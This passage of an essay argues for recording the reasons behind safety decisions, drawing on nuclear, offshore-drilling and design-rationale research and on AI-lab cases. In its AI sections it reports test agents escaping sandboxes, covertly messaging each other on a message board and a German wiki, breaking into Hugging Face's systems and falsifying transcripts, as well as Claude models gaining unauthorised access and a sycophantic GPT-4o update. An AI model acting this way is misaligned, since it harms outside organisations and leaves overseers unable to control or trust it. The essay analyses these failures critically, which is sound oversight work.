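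A record might have led to an earlier shutdown, because NRC staff would have had to examine FirstEnergy's measures closely to write down how they reduced the risk. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing". The NRC had also misunderstood one of them, believing that FirstEnergy would assign an operator solely to emergency cooling, when the company meant an operator who also had other duties. But a record would not have prevented the corrosion, which had probably developed over several years, and an earlier shutdown would have revealed the hole only about seven weeks sooner. The main benefit of a record would therefore have been to explain the decision.

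The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance, but later accepted much of the criticism. GAO notes that in December 2005 the NRC issued a final procedure for making and documenting urgent decisions that its other processes don't cover.

Of the three cases, this one is closest to a decision at an AI lab. The NRC had to decide whether something already running could continue before a safety inspection, when the evidence was incomplete and stopping would be expensive. Anthropic's former goal of allowing temporary internal use of a model before finishing its audit involved a similar choice. But GAO and the inspector general could examine the NRC's internal files. Outsiders usually have no such right at an AI company, so a record there would help them only if they could get access.

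### Macondo: a plan that kept changing

BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The crew was sealing the drilled well so that the rig could leave, a procedure called "temporary abandonment". They were replacing the drilling mud, a heavy fluid that had helped to hold down the oil and gas, with much lighter seawater. They were relying on cement at the bottom of the well, but the cement failed.

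The order of the steps was therefore important, and BP kept changing it. *Deep Water* (2011), the main report of the presidential commission on the spill, compares four versions of the procedure:

- 12 April: the crew would lock the top of the well's steel lining in place and then set a second cement plug, about 6,000 feet below sea level. The plan had no negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in the well to see whether anything leaks in.
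- 14 April: an engineer's email added the test. The crew would set the second plug while the heavy mud was still in place.
- 16 April: BP sent the regulator a procedure that differed from both.
- 20 April: the instructions that reached the rig that morning put the plug at 8,367 feet, and had the crew set it only after replacing the mud with seawater.

The plan of 14 April called for a second cement barrier in the well before the crew removed the mud above it, but the final plan did not. The commission found no evidence that these changes had gone through a formal risk assessment or BP's process for approving changes.

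A separate inquiry by the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator reached a similar view. It found "no evidence that BP performed a formal risk assessment" of critical operational decisions in the days before the blowout (quoted in Business Insurance, 2011). It also listed last-minute changes to plans among the causes of the deaths and pollution (quoted in *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2011).

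It seems more likely that nobody assessed BP's late changes as a whole than that its engineers weighed the risks without writing anything down. The investigators had emails, company documents and repeated interviews with many members of the well team. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), BP did not adequately identify or address the risks those changes created, and its instructions to the rig often had too little detail.

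If there was no assessment, a form filled in afterwards would have contained little. A rule requiring a written reason before each change might have done more, because somebody would have had to compare the new order of steps with the old one. The crew could also have learned from the written reason how much now depended on the negative pressure test. That test clearly showed a leak, but BP's supervisors on the rig misread it. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also found that the crew went on to replace the mud although the tests had not shown that the cement was sound. A record of reasons would not have directly corrected the misreading. Having to write down the reasons might have prevented the blowout by improving the plan, but the document itself would mostly have helped the investigators.

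An AI lab that changes its testing plan in the week before a release is in a similar position. Writing a sentence or two about each change before making it would take little time, and might help the lab notice that several changes, each reasonable on its own, together remove a safeguard.

### Judging a decision when the result is known

Investigators know the outcome of a decision, and this can make them judge it unfairly. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), made this point in defending the staff over Davis-Besse. Replying to the inspector general on behalf of all the commissioners, he said that criticising a decision about cracks because of corrosion that nobody knew about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The staff had been right about the cracks. The inspection found 24 of them in 5 of the 69 nozzles. Only one ran around a nozzle, the direction that could make the nozzle break off,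 and it did not go all the way through the wall. Meserve nevertheless agreed that the staff should have documented the basis for their decision earlier.

Two classic sets of experiments suggest that this worry is justified. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. Readers who were not told the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Readers given different endings also disagreed about which facts in the account were relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates still leaned towards what they believed had happened. This tendency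 to overestimate how predictable a known result was is called hindsight bias.

Outcome bias is a different mistake: judging a decision to be worse because it turned out badly, even with full knowledge of what the decider knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for it in five experiments with students in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. If the longer life expectancy applies to patients who survive the operation, the man could expect 0.92 × 15, or 13.8, more years with it and 10 without it, so the decision looks reasonable. The students still rated it lower when they read that the man had died than when they read that he had lived. Students whom the researchers asked thought they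 should ignore the result, but they failed to.

A record written at the time should help more with hindsight bias than with outcome bias. If a lab writes in March that it sees a 10% chance of some failure, an investigator in September doesn't have to guess what the risk looked like in March. But Baron and Hershey's students were told the options, the odds and the benefit, which is equivalent to having a perfect record, and the bad result still affected their judgement. Professional investigators may do better than students judging invented cases, but a lab can't assume that a good record will lead them to judge it fairly.

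Records don't always favour the people who made the decision, either. The NRC staff had a preliminary technical assessment of nozzle cracks, dated 6 November 2001, which supports Meserve's claim that they had studied the problem they were worried about. But GAO also found an internal NRC memo from December 1994, which concluded that a leak through a cracked nozzle could corrode the reactor lid. The NRC had not treated this as urgent, because some analyses suggested that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. By late 2001 nearly seven years had passed since the memo, and any leak that already existed in 1994 would have been corroding the lid for longer. The reasoning was on file, including an estimate of how long it would remain valid, but it didn't help. One of the NRC's engineers told the inspector general that corrosion of the lid "was not on the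 radar screen". A record of this kind would have been more useful if it had included a date on which somebody had to reopen it.

### Rebuilding reasons after they are lost

Organisations can need the reasons for old decisions even when there has been no accident. A nuclear plant's design basis states what each part has to do and the limits, such as temperatures and pressures, within which its designers expected it to work. An engineer who wants to replace a valve decades later needs this information. By the early 1990s, many US plants no longer had all the documents behind their design bases.

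The NRC's *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (1991) reports that many power companies had begun to rebuild the missing material but had reached no clear consensus on what a design-basis document should contain, which supporting documents were needed at a minimum, or what to do about missing or inadequate documents. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says that such projects "can be costly and time consuming", and that the role of the original designers and suppliers may have changed considerably by the time a plant needs their help.

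This supports the case for recording reasons early, although an AI lab's difficulties would be somewhat different. A lab that has kept an old model can repeat a test on it, much as engineers can measure a pipe and recalculate the pressure it can bear. But repeating the test wouldn't show why a manager thought a 20% score was acceptable, or which objection the manager had considered and rejected. If the people involved have left or forgotten, that reasoning may be impossible to reconstruct.

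### How much the accidents can show

People studied these decisions closely because they ended badly or nearly did. Nobody investigates an uneventful rocket launch that carefully, so we don't know what share of safe projects also fail to record their reasons. Without that number, we can't tell from these cases whether failing to record reasons makes accidents more likely.

An invented example shows how much the share of safe projects without records matters. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 projects end in an accident, and that 90 of those 100 had no record of their main reasons. If 80% of the safe projects also lacked one, about 0.11% of projects without records had an accident, compared with 0.05% of those with records, so the risk is roughly twice as high. If only 20% of the safe projects lacked records, the figures are about 0.45% and 0.0125%, and the risk is 36 times as high. Investigators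 who looked only at the 100 accidents would find the same 90 missing records in both cases.

The little evidence available suggests that missing reasons are common. Many nuclear plants had lost design documents and went on operating without a major accident. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year as they had for Davis-Besse. They did not say how well they documented the others, but if many were as poorly documented, very few of those decisions can have led to a hole in a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse.

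Even if missing records were strongly linked to accidents, both might have a common cause. Managers in a hurry may skip both the paperwork and the safety checks, in which case better paperwork alone would change little. This is a plausible reading of Macondo, where the chief counsel's team traced every technical failure back to management. It also fits Davis-Besse, where the NRC's guidance already required enough documentation for "proper scrutiny" of its decisions by authorised outside agencies, but the staff did not follow it. Accidents can also happen despite good records, as when the Ariane 5 project lost its rocket even though its documents were excellent.

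The claim that records help to explain decisions is less affected by this problem. GAO could not judge the Davis-Besse decision, partly because of gaps in the file, and that would be true even if many safe decisions had equally poor files. But investigators can often recover much without a formal record. The inspector general reconstructed two votes from people's memories. NIRS, a group opposed to nuclear power, published a report that used internal documents and emails to argue that the NRC had knowingly broken its own safety rules. Yet the NRC's commissioners, looking back on the same events, considered the decision a sound technical judgement, and the interviews and emails did not settle whether the cost to FirstEnergy had driven it.

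## What incidents and disputes at AI labs show about missing reasons

When a safety decision at an AI lab goes wrong or causes a dispute, the public usually learns the reasons from the company's account, from leaks, or from outsiders given access by the company. In the main cases so far, these sources have revealed a lot about what happened but much less about why particular people decided as they did.

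### Sam Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its public reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, OpenAI agreed to rehire him. A special committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents for its review. It found that the old board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. The board had removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its powers, but in a hurry and without giving Altman a chance to answer, and that his conduct "did not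 mandate removal".

Only a few paragraphs of these findings are public. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a long New Yorker investigation of Altman that the inquiry had produced no written report. Tech Brew listed this among the failures of safeguards at OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz also reported that a board member thought no written report was needed. That view has some merit, since the committee had to advise the board on whether to keep Altman, and WilmerHale had briefed it several times. But nobody who missed the briefings can check how the lawyers reached their conclusions.

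Above all, outsiders can't establish what Altman was supposedly less than candid about. In one reported dispute, he told the board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. A board member asked for the paperwork and reportedly found that the panel had not approved all of them. If so, part of the lost trust concerned safety, although WilmerHale found that worries about product safety did not cause the dismissal. Both could be true, because a board can stop believing what an executive tells it about safety reviews without thinking that any product is dangerous. A written report could have shown whether WilmerHale looked into the episode and what it concluded.

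Much of what is known about the old board's reasons comes from private papers that reached the reporters. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had compiled memos about Altman, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had taken more than 200 pages of notes while he worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The papers were written at the time, but by Altman's critics. In reply, OpenAI points to the outcome of the review, after which the new board expressed full confidence in Altman. In an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that some people at the company felt things had been "deliberately not documented", a claim that is very hard to prove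 or disprove.

A dated list of the GPT-4 features the panel had approved would have settled the disagreement about them, even without reasons. The dispute over the dismissal required a fuller record, with a statement from November 2023 of the incidents the board was relying on. The board might not have been able to publish such a statement about a named employee, but WilmerHale could have compared it with what the directors later said in interviews.

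### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later and published a detailed explanation on 2 May, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

The decision was whether to release the update despite some testers' doubts. OpenAI had four kinds of evidence, which Interconnects lists:

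- offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that a company runs before release
- spot checks by expert testers, who talk to the model and look for odd behaviour
- safety evaluations in high-risk subjects
- A/B tests, in which a small number of real users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

OpenAI wrote that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody named sycophancy as the problem during this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

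According to OpenAI, the company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results solely because of the testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was following the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

The favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked, because none of them measured what was bothering the testers, and an A/B test of whether users like a model may well reward flattery. But a lab that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them, and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky.

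OpenAI's explanation covers several fields of a decision record: the question, the evidence, the objection and the reason for overruling it. It doesn't name the person who decided. It also presents only two options, releasing the update or withholding it, when the company could, for example, have waited a week and designed a test for whatever the testers had noticed.

OpenAI gave these reasons voluntarily and soon, but it already knew how the update had turned out. The testers' remark might have seemed trivial if the update had gone well, and outsiders don't know how many testers were uneasy or how strongly they put it. There had also been a sign of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Altman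 asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. A note written on the day of the release decision could have shown whether anyone connected those emails with the testers' doubts.

A decision record would have added little to what the public learned, since OpenAI published a frank explanation within a week. It might have done more to improve the decision itself. Anyone who had to write a reply to "it feels off" would have looked for a test result that answered it and would have found none. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release.

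### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. But the agents could fetch software from an internal server called Artifactory, and some found ways to use it to reach the internet and leave messages for each other.

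OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post about the incident on 26 August. They show that staff saw signs of trouble at three points before the break-in.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Reasons in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board; forbidden internet access | Not stated | None |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | None |
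| 5 to 7 July | An administrator-level takeover of Artifactory | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests | They had blocked the known attack routes; leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July.

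Very little is known about the judgement in May. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team "observed an agent engage in message board activity" and saw forbidden internet access at around the same time. It does not identify the team, or explain what the team concluded and whom it told. The team may have noticed something strange and gone back to work without making any decision. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly found that engineers did not understand the wider significance of what they had seen until an audit in July. This is a plausible explanation for the lack of action, but hindsight tends to produce explanations of this kind.

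OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how serious the lapse was. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". OpenAI admits a mistake only in the second wording, and a reader can't tell which is fairer without knowing what the team saw. In the first message on the board, on 12 May, one agent asked any other for a missing file. Someone who had seen only messages like that might reasonably have thought them curious rather than dangerous.

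The advice of 27 June is easier to assess, because somebody clearly made a judgement. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI does not report whether the on-call staff knew this. Letting the test continue may have been defensible if they thought the agents had only ordinary access, but it is much harder to defend if they knew about the administrator rights. One line recording what access the staff assumed the agents had would have shown which was the case.

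Accounts of the July response have also changed. After OpenAI executives spoke at a security conference in early August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down in early July. According to OpenAI's later blog post, rebuilding the server cleared the message board as a side effect, and the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed. Fortune may have simplified what the executives said, but a record from 5 July would show whether OpenAI tried and failed to stop the agents communicating or made the different mistake of never learning that they were.

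The agents' reasoning is much better documented than the staff's. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the incident on its premises for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses these records to show why agents joined the attack even when they recognised that it was outside their task. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents during training, including the events of May.

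Senator Blumenthal's office, citing the New York Times, complained in a letter (2026) that OpenAI had dictated the terms of this review and allowed data from only a single week. METR's account is a little more favourable to the company. It says that the official period began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later, and that OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied more data. Still, a longer period would have revealed little more about the staff's reasons unless the investigators could also have interviewed the staff or read their messages about those decisions.

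Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report contained essentially no reasoning from the models "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either". As a result, the public can read how one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO", but not why an on-call employee thought the test could continue.

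One possible reason for the lack of monitoring came out through a leak. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September. According to the report, two employees emailed executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI's published explanation is that it had software for monitoring agents' reasoning but had concentrated on internal coding work and did not run the software on these tests. The two accounts are compatible, but only the leaked one mentions the release schedule. The emails concern monitoring in general, so they don't show what the team thought in May or why the on-call staff gave their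 advice in June.

OpenAI's decision not to tell the public about a related incident is just as hard to explain. Its agents had used a quiet German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Independent researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that somebody there had noticed. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, called the incident similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. It did not say what it had known or when. The visits could show roughly when OpenAI found out, but not why it stayed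 silent. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework, according to *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (The Irish Times, 2026).

Some of the people who could explain OpenAI's decisions have since left. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. Because OpenAI has not published the specific reasons, outsiders cannot tell which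 account is right.

More may still emerge. State attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Representative Casar's office has pressed the company to say how many times its models have gained unauthorised access to the internet. In its earlier reply, OpenAI mentioned the May and June activity in a footnote but did not describe the events or say how many there were.

Of all these cases, the advice of 27 June is the one where a decision record would have helped most for the least effort. In four or five lines, the staff could have written down what they had seen, what they assumed about the agents' access, why they let the test continue and what would change their minds. Investigators would then have known much of what they can't now establish. The note might also have prevented the break-in, but only if it had reached the leaders who dealt with the takeover of Artifactory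 eight days later. The responders in June already knew about the message board, so the company had the information but did not get it to the right people. A rule about whom to tell might have worked as well as a record of reasons.

OpenAI's remedy consists mostly of such rules. Its plan covers which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore need a reason to continue, whereas in June the on-call staff could advise that there was no need to stop. The published plan doesn't require staff to record that reason, although doing so would add little work once they had one.

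### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests for similar behaviour. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's working systems.

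This is a strong example of how stored logs can help. Anthropic could use them to investigate a new question that nobody had saved them to answer. Reading a sample would probably have missed the four incidents. If each occupied one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 3% chance of including any of them.

The results still depended on how well Anthropic searched, as the late discovery of the fourth incident suggests. Transcripts can also be wrong. In the OpenAI case, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked, making it look as if they had run a different command. The changes it found were small.

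Even an accurate transcript covers only the test itself, so it can show that a model reached the internet but not why the people who set up the test thought it couldn't. They may have checked the other company's environment themselves, accepted its assurance, or never considered the matter, and each would call for a different remedy. Transcripts also would not show who approved the tests or whether anyone had considered searching for such incidents earlier. Some of this information may survive in contracts and emails. A short record made when Anthropic chose the environment, stating who had checked the internet connection and how, would have shown investigators where to start.

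### Reasons for holding back

OpenAI has been more willing to explain why it stopped work than why it carried on. In its August blog post, it said it had paused some training of the models it planned to release so that it had time to strengthen the security of its research systems and test them by attacking them. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". The need for more evidence is close to a condition for reopening the decision, but OpenAI did not specify how much would be enough.

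In September, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model, citing safety concerns about whether it stayed within the scope of its task and what users had authorised, and whether it accurately told users what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt, but said OpenAI had not publicly defined what staying within scope and authorisation meant. He added that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

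The public therefore knows what kind of behaviour worried OpenAI, but not how badly the model performed or what result would have been acceptable. OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company has not said which senior people now decide whether to hold a model back.

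The reasons matter most when the halt ends, as with Anthropic's later pause. To tell whether the model had improved or the company had lowered its standard, a reviewer would need OpenAI to have written down in September which results were unacceptable and what would count as fixed.

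## The objection that records cost too much and go unread

A note about the advice of 27 June would have taken OpenAI's on-call staff a few minutes to write, but it would mostly have helped later investigators. Design researchers have worried for decades that one person does the work of recording the reasons for a decision while someone else, often a stranger, benefits.

According to the Design Rationale Group, designers tend to find such records dull and more trouble than they are worth, although they are often delighted to explain the interesting parts of a design to each other. A company can order its staff to write records, but people who see no use in them are likely to write them badly.

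The reader may not gain much either. Nobody can foresee every question a later reader will have, and a reader who fails two or three times to find an answer will probably stop looking. Burge (2008) wrote in *Design rationale* that more than 30 years of research had not established whether recorded reasons were worth the cost of collecting them. Many of the research projects, perhaps most, had included little or no empirical evaluation.

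### Three ways to write down one argument

Researchers first tried to make recording reasons less work by using better notations. Suppose a lab's staff are deciding how many attempts a model should get at each task in a test of a dangerous capability. The number of attempts was the weak point in the model A example.

Horst Rittel, a planning theorist, helped to devise the oldest of the common notations around 1970, for disputes over public planning. He called it an issue-based information system, or IBIS. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. The staff might write:

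- Issue: how many attempts should the model get at each task?
- Position: one. For: the test takes only two days. Against: a determined user would try again.
- Position: ten. For: this is closer to what a determined user would do. Against: it could take ten times as much computing power.

An argument can lead to a new issue, such as how much the extra attempts would add to the score. Staff can write all this down during the meeting. The record then includes the ideas they abandoned as well as the answer they reached, but it gets long quickly.

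A notation from around 1991, called questions, options and criteria, or QOC, arranges the same material by the standards that the options have to meet. Its users normally draw a diagram, with solid lines from each option to the criteria it satisfies and dotted lines to those it doesn't. A table does the same job:

| Option | Close to real misuse | Cheap | Finished before the planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
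| One attempt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ten attempts | Yes | No | No |
| Ten attempts, on a sample of 40 tasks | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The third option looks rather good when laid out like this, and people in a meeting who argued only about one attempt or ten could easily have missed it. But somebody has to turn a messy discussion into criteria, which takes more effort than taking notes and loses the order in which people raised their points.

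Architecture decision records, which teams now keep beside their code, require less detail. The entry might read "We will allow one attempt per task, because the test must finish this week." It takes a few minutes to write, and the team can find it where they already work. The author decides whether to mention the sample of 40 tasks.

### How many questions the documents answered

Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, measured how many of designers' questions such documents could answer. The designers were working with an existing solution to a mechanical engineering problem, and the documents gave the reasons behind it.

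The usual figure for the share of designers' questions that the documents answered is 41%, but later papers differ on which questions it covers. Burge and Brown, in *Rationale-Based Support for Software Maintenance*, report that half of the questions were about reasons and that the documents answered 41% of those, which would be about a fifth of all the questions. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) gives 41% as the share of all the designers' questions.

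On either reading, the documents didn't answer most of the questions. But if half the questions were about reasons, the designers clearly wanted to know them. Whether an answer rate of 41% is poor also depends on the alternative. Asking the original designer in person will usually work better than reading a file, but if that designer has left the company, the alternative may be to guess.

The best-known field trial concerned the people who wrote the records. *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Burgess Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990) describes how a software project at the computer company NCR used IBIS in its ordinary work. Burge and Brown summarise the trials of two IBIS tools, one text-based and one graphical, as showing that the method was useful while teams were settling requirements and designing the system, and that it made meetings more productive.

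If that is right, the people who wrote the records benefited from them immediately, and the objection is much weaker. But a report on one project can't show how the same team would have done without the notation. A team willing to try an unusual method may also have been unusually well organised.

### Experiments with and without the reasons

Several researchers have since run controlled comparisons, in which some people get the reasons for a design and others don't. The results mostly favour giving people the reasons, but the experiments are small.

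Bratthall and colleagues (2000) asked people to change two software systems. Burge and Brown report that those who had the designers' reasons worked faster and made more correct changes on one system, but that the results for the other were inconclusive.

Burge and Brown ran a trial with 20 graduate students and professional programmers, who had to alter an ageing program for booking conference rooms. The researchers timed both the whole task and the search for the right piece of code, which was half the exercise. One group used standard programming software. The other also had the recorded reasons and SEURAT, a tool that links them to the code. The SEURAT group was faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool helped less experienced people more than experts, although the researchers expected that harder tasks would change this.

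SEURAT can also check the reasons, which may matter more for an AI lab than the timings. The booking program stored the room and building names together, on the assumption that customers normally combined them. When a user marks that assumption as no longer true, the tool adds up the remaining arguments and warns that the other option now has more support. A lab with its records in this form could mark "five points is enough to allow for weak testing" as false and get a list of every release that depended on it, without anyone rereading all the files. But someone would first have to enter every argument in a structured form, which is the kind of work people avoid.

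*Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) reports the clearest positive result. In the study, 50 master's students took over an invented project, a hospital management system whose original designers had left. The requirements had changed, so the students had to reconsider the old design choices. Each student handled two decisions, one documented with only its outcome and the other with its reasons as well. This is very close to the difference between an outcome-only record and a full one.

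The students with reasons had them in numerical form. For each decision, the papers scored how important each goal was and how well each option met it. An option's benefit is the sum of importance multiplied by fit. Applied to the lab's choice about attempts, with invented scores from 1 to 5, the method works like this:

| | Realism (fit) | Low cost (fit) | Benefit if importance is 2 and 3 | Benefit if importance is 5 and 2 |
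|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 5 | 2×2 + 3×5 = 19 | 5×2 + 2×5 = 20 |
| Ten attempts | 5 | 1 | 2×5 + 3×1 = 13 | 5×5 + 2×1 = 27 |

At first, the lab gives cost more weight, so it chooses one attempt over ten. If it later decides that realism matters most, it can keep the scores and change only the weights, and it would then choose ten attempts. A newcomer who knows only that the lab chose one attempt has to work out all the scores again.

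Working alone, the students chose correctly 86% of the time with the reasons and 64% without them. They then met in teams of five to agree on a set of decisions. The teams were right 67% of the time with the reasons and 11% without. Both differences were statistically significant. One of the ten decisions was so hard that no student got it right without the reasons.

The result for teams is probably less dramatic than it looks. The researchers dropped one team for careless timekeeping, so the percentages represent six teams out of nine and one out of nine. Each team's decision also involved five separate choices. If the researchers counted a decision as correct only when all five were right, individual success rates of 86% and 64% would produce team rates of about 47% (0.86⁵) and 11% (0.64⁵) even without discussion. Most of the wider gap could come from the scoring.

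A more serious weakness is how the study defined a correct answer. The researchers had no independent answer key, so they counted the most common choice as correct, noting that they also judged it the most useful option. The documents contained usefulness scores, which brought the students given the documents much of the way to the expected answer, whereas an auditor of a release decision has no such scores to add up.

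Reading the reasons did not significantly change how long the students took per decision. Individuals took 11 minutes with the reasons and 10 without, and teams took 17 minutes with them and 19 without.

Only one of these trials relied wholly on experienced practitioners. In *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, De Jong, Van Der Werf and colleagues (2019) gave some of ten experienced architects a method they named the Rationale Capture Cycle, for recording their reasons as they designed. These architects produced better designs than the control group, so the benefit went to the people who wrote the reasons, as in the NCR trial. The researchers also found a strong correlation between good reasons and good designs, but better architects may produce more of both. With ten people, one or two talented architects in the group that used the method could account for much of the difference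 between the groups.

### What teams do when the choice is theirs

If recording reasons is so useful, we would expect more people to do it. Hooey and Foyle (2007), in *Requirements for a Design Rationale Capture Tool to Support NASA's Complex Systems*, found that people rarely recorded the reasons for design decisions in a systematic and usable form, which they attributed to a lack of adequate tools. Plain-text decision records have since removed most of the technical difficulty, because programmers can write them with software they already use.

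Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and found that few projects kept such records, though the number was rising every year. About half the projects with records had between one and five. Where teams used them more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period.

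*Context Matters* (2026) takes the small numbers as a sign that many teams give up after a pilot, and Buchgeher and colleagues also suspected that teams had tried the idea without committing to it. That is plausible, but a small project may have made only four decisions worth recording. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), the search covered public projects and looked for files in one text format that contained the word "decision" and had a suitable name or folder. The researchers checked the results by hand and ended up with 921 projects. This search would miss companies that keep their records in a private wiki.

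In *Architecture Decision Records*, Garcia de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) compared features of the records in the same 921 projects, such as length and how often people updated them, with measures of project quality, such as signs of badly structured code and the time taken to resolve reported problems. The correlations were mostly small. They don't support the large effects found in the student experiments, but they don't prove that records are useless either, because teams may write most about the systems that give them the most trouble.

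They also found that about 63% of the 5,800 records already had the status "accepted" or an equivalent when they were created. The team may have debated a draft elsewhere before filing it. If not, they wrote the record after making the decision, so writing it can't have improved the decision. Since that improvement is the only benefit to the writer, such a record is paperwork that helps only other people.

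Records also go out of date. *Lore* (2026), which proposes storing reasons in the notes programmers attach to each code change, says that decision records "routinely go stale" because somebody has to maintain them separately. A stale record can mislead a programmer who relies on it to change the system, but an accident investigator wants a record that nobody has changed since the day of the decision. A lab that marks old records as superseded instead of rewriting them preserves the originals for investigators and avoids the work of updating them.

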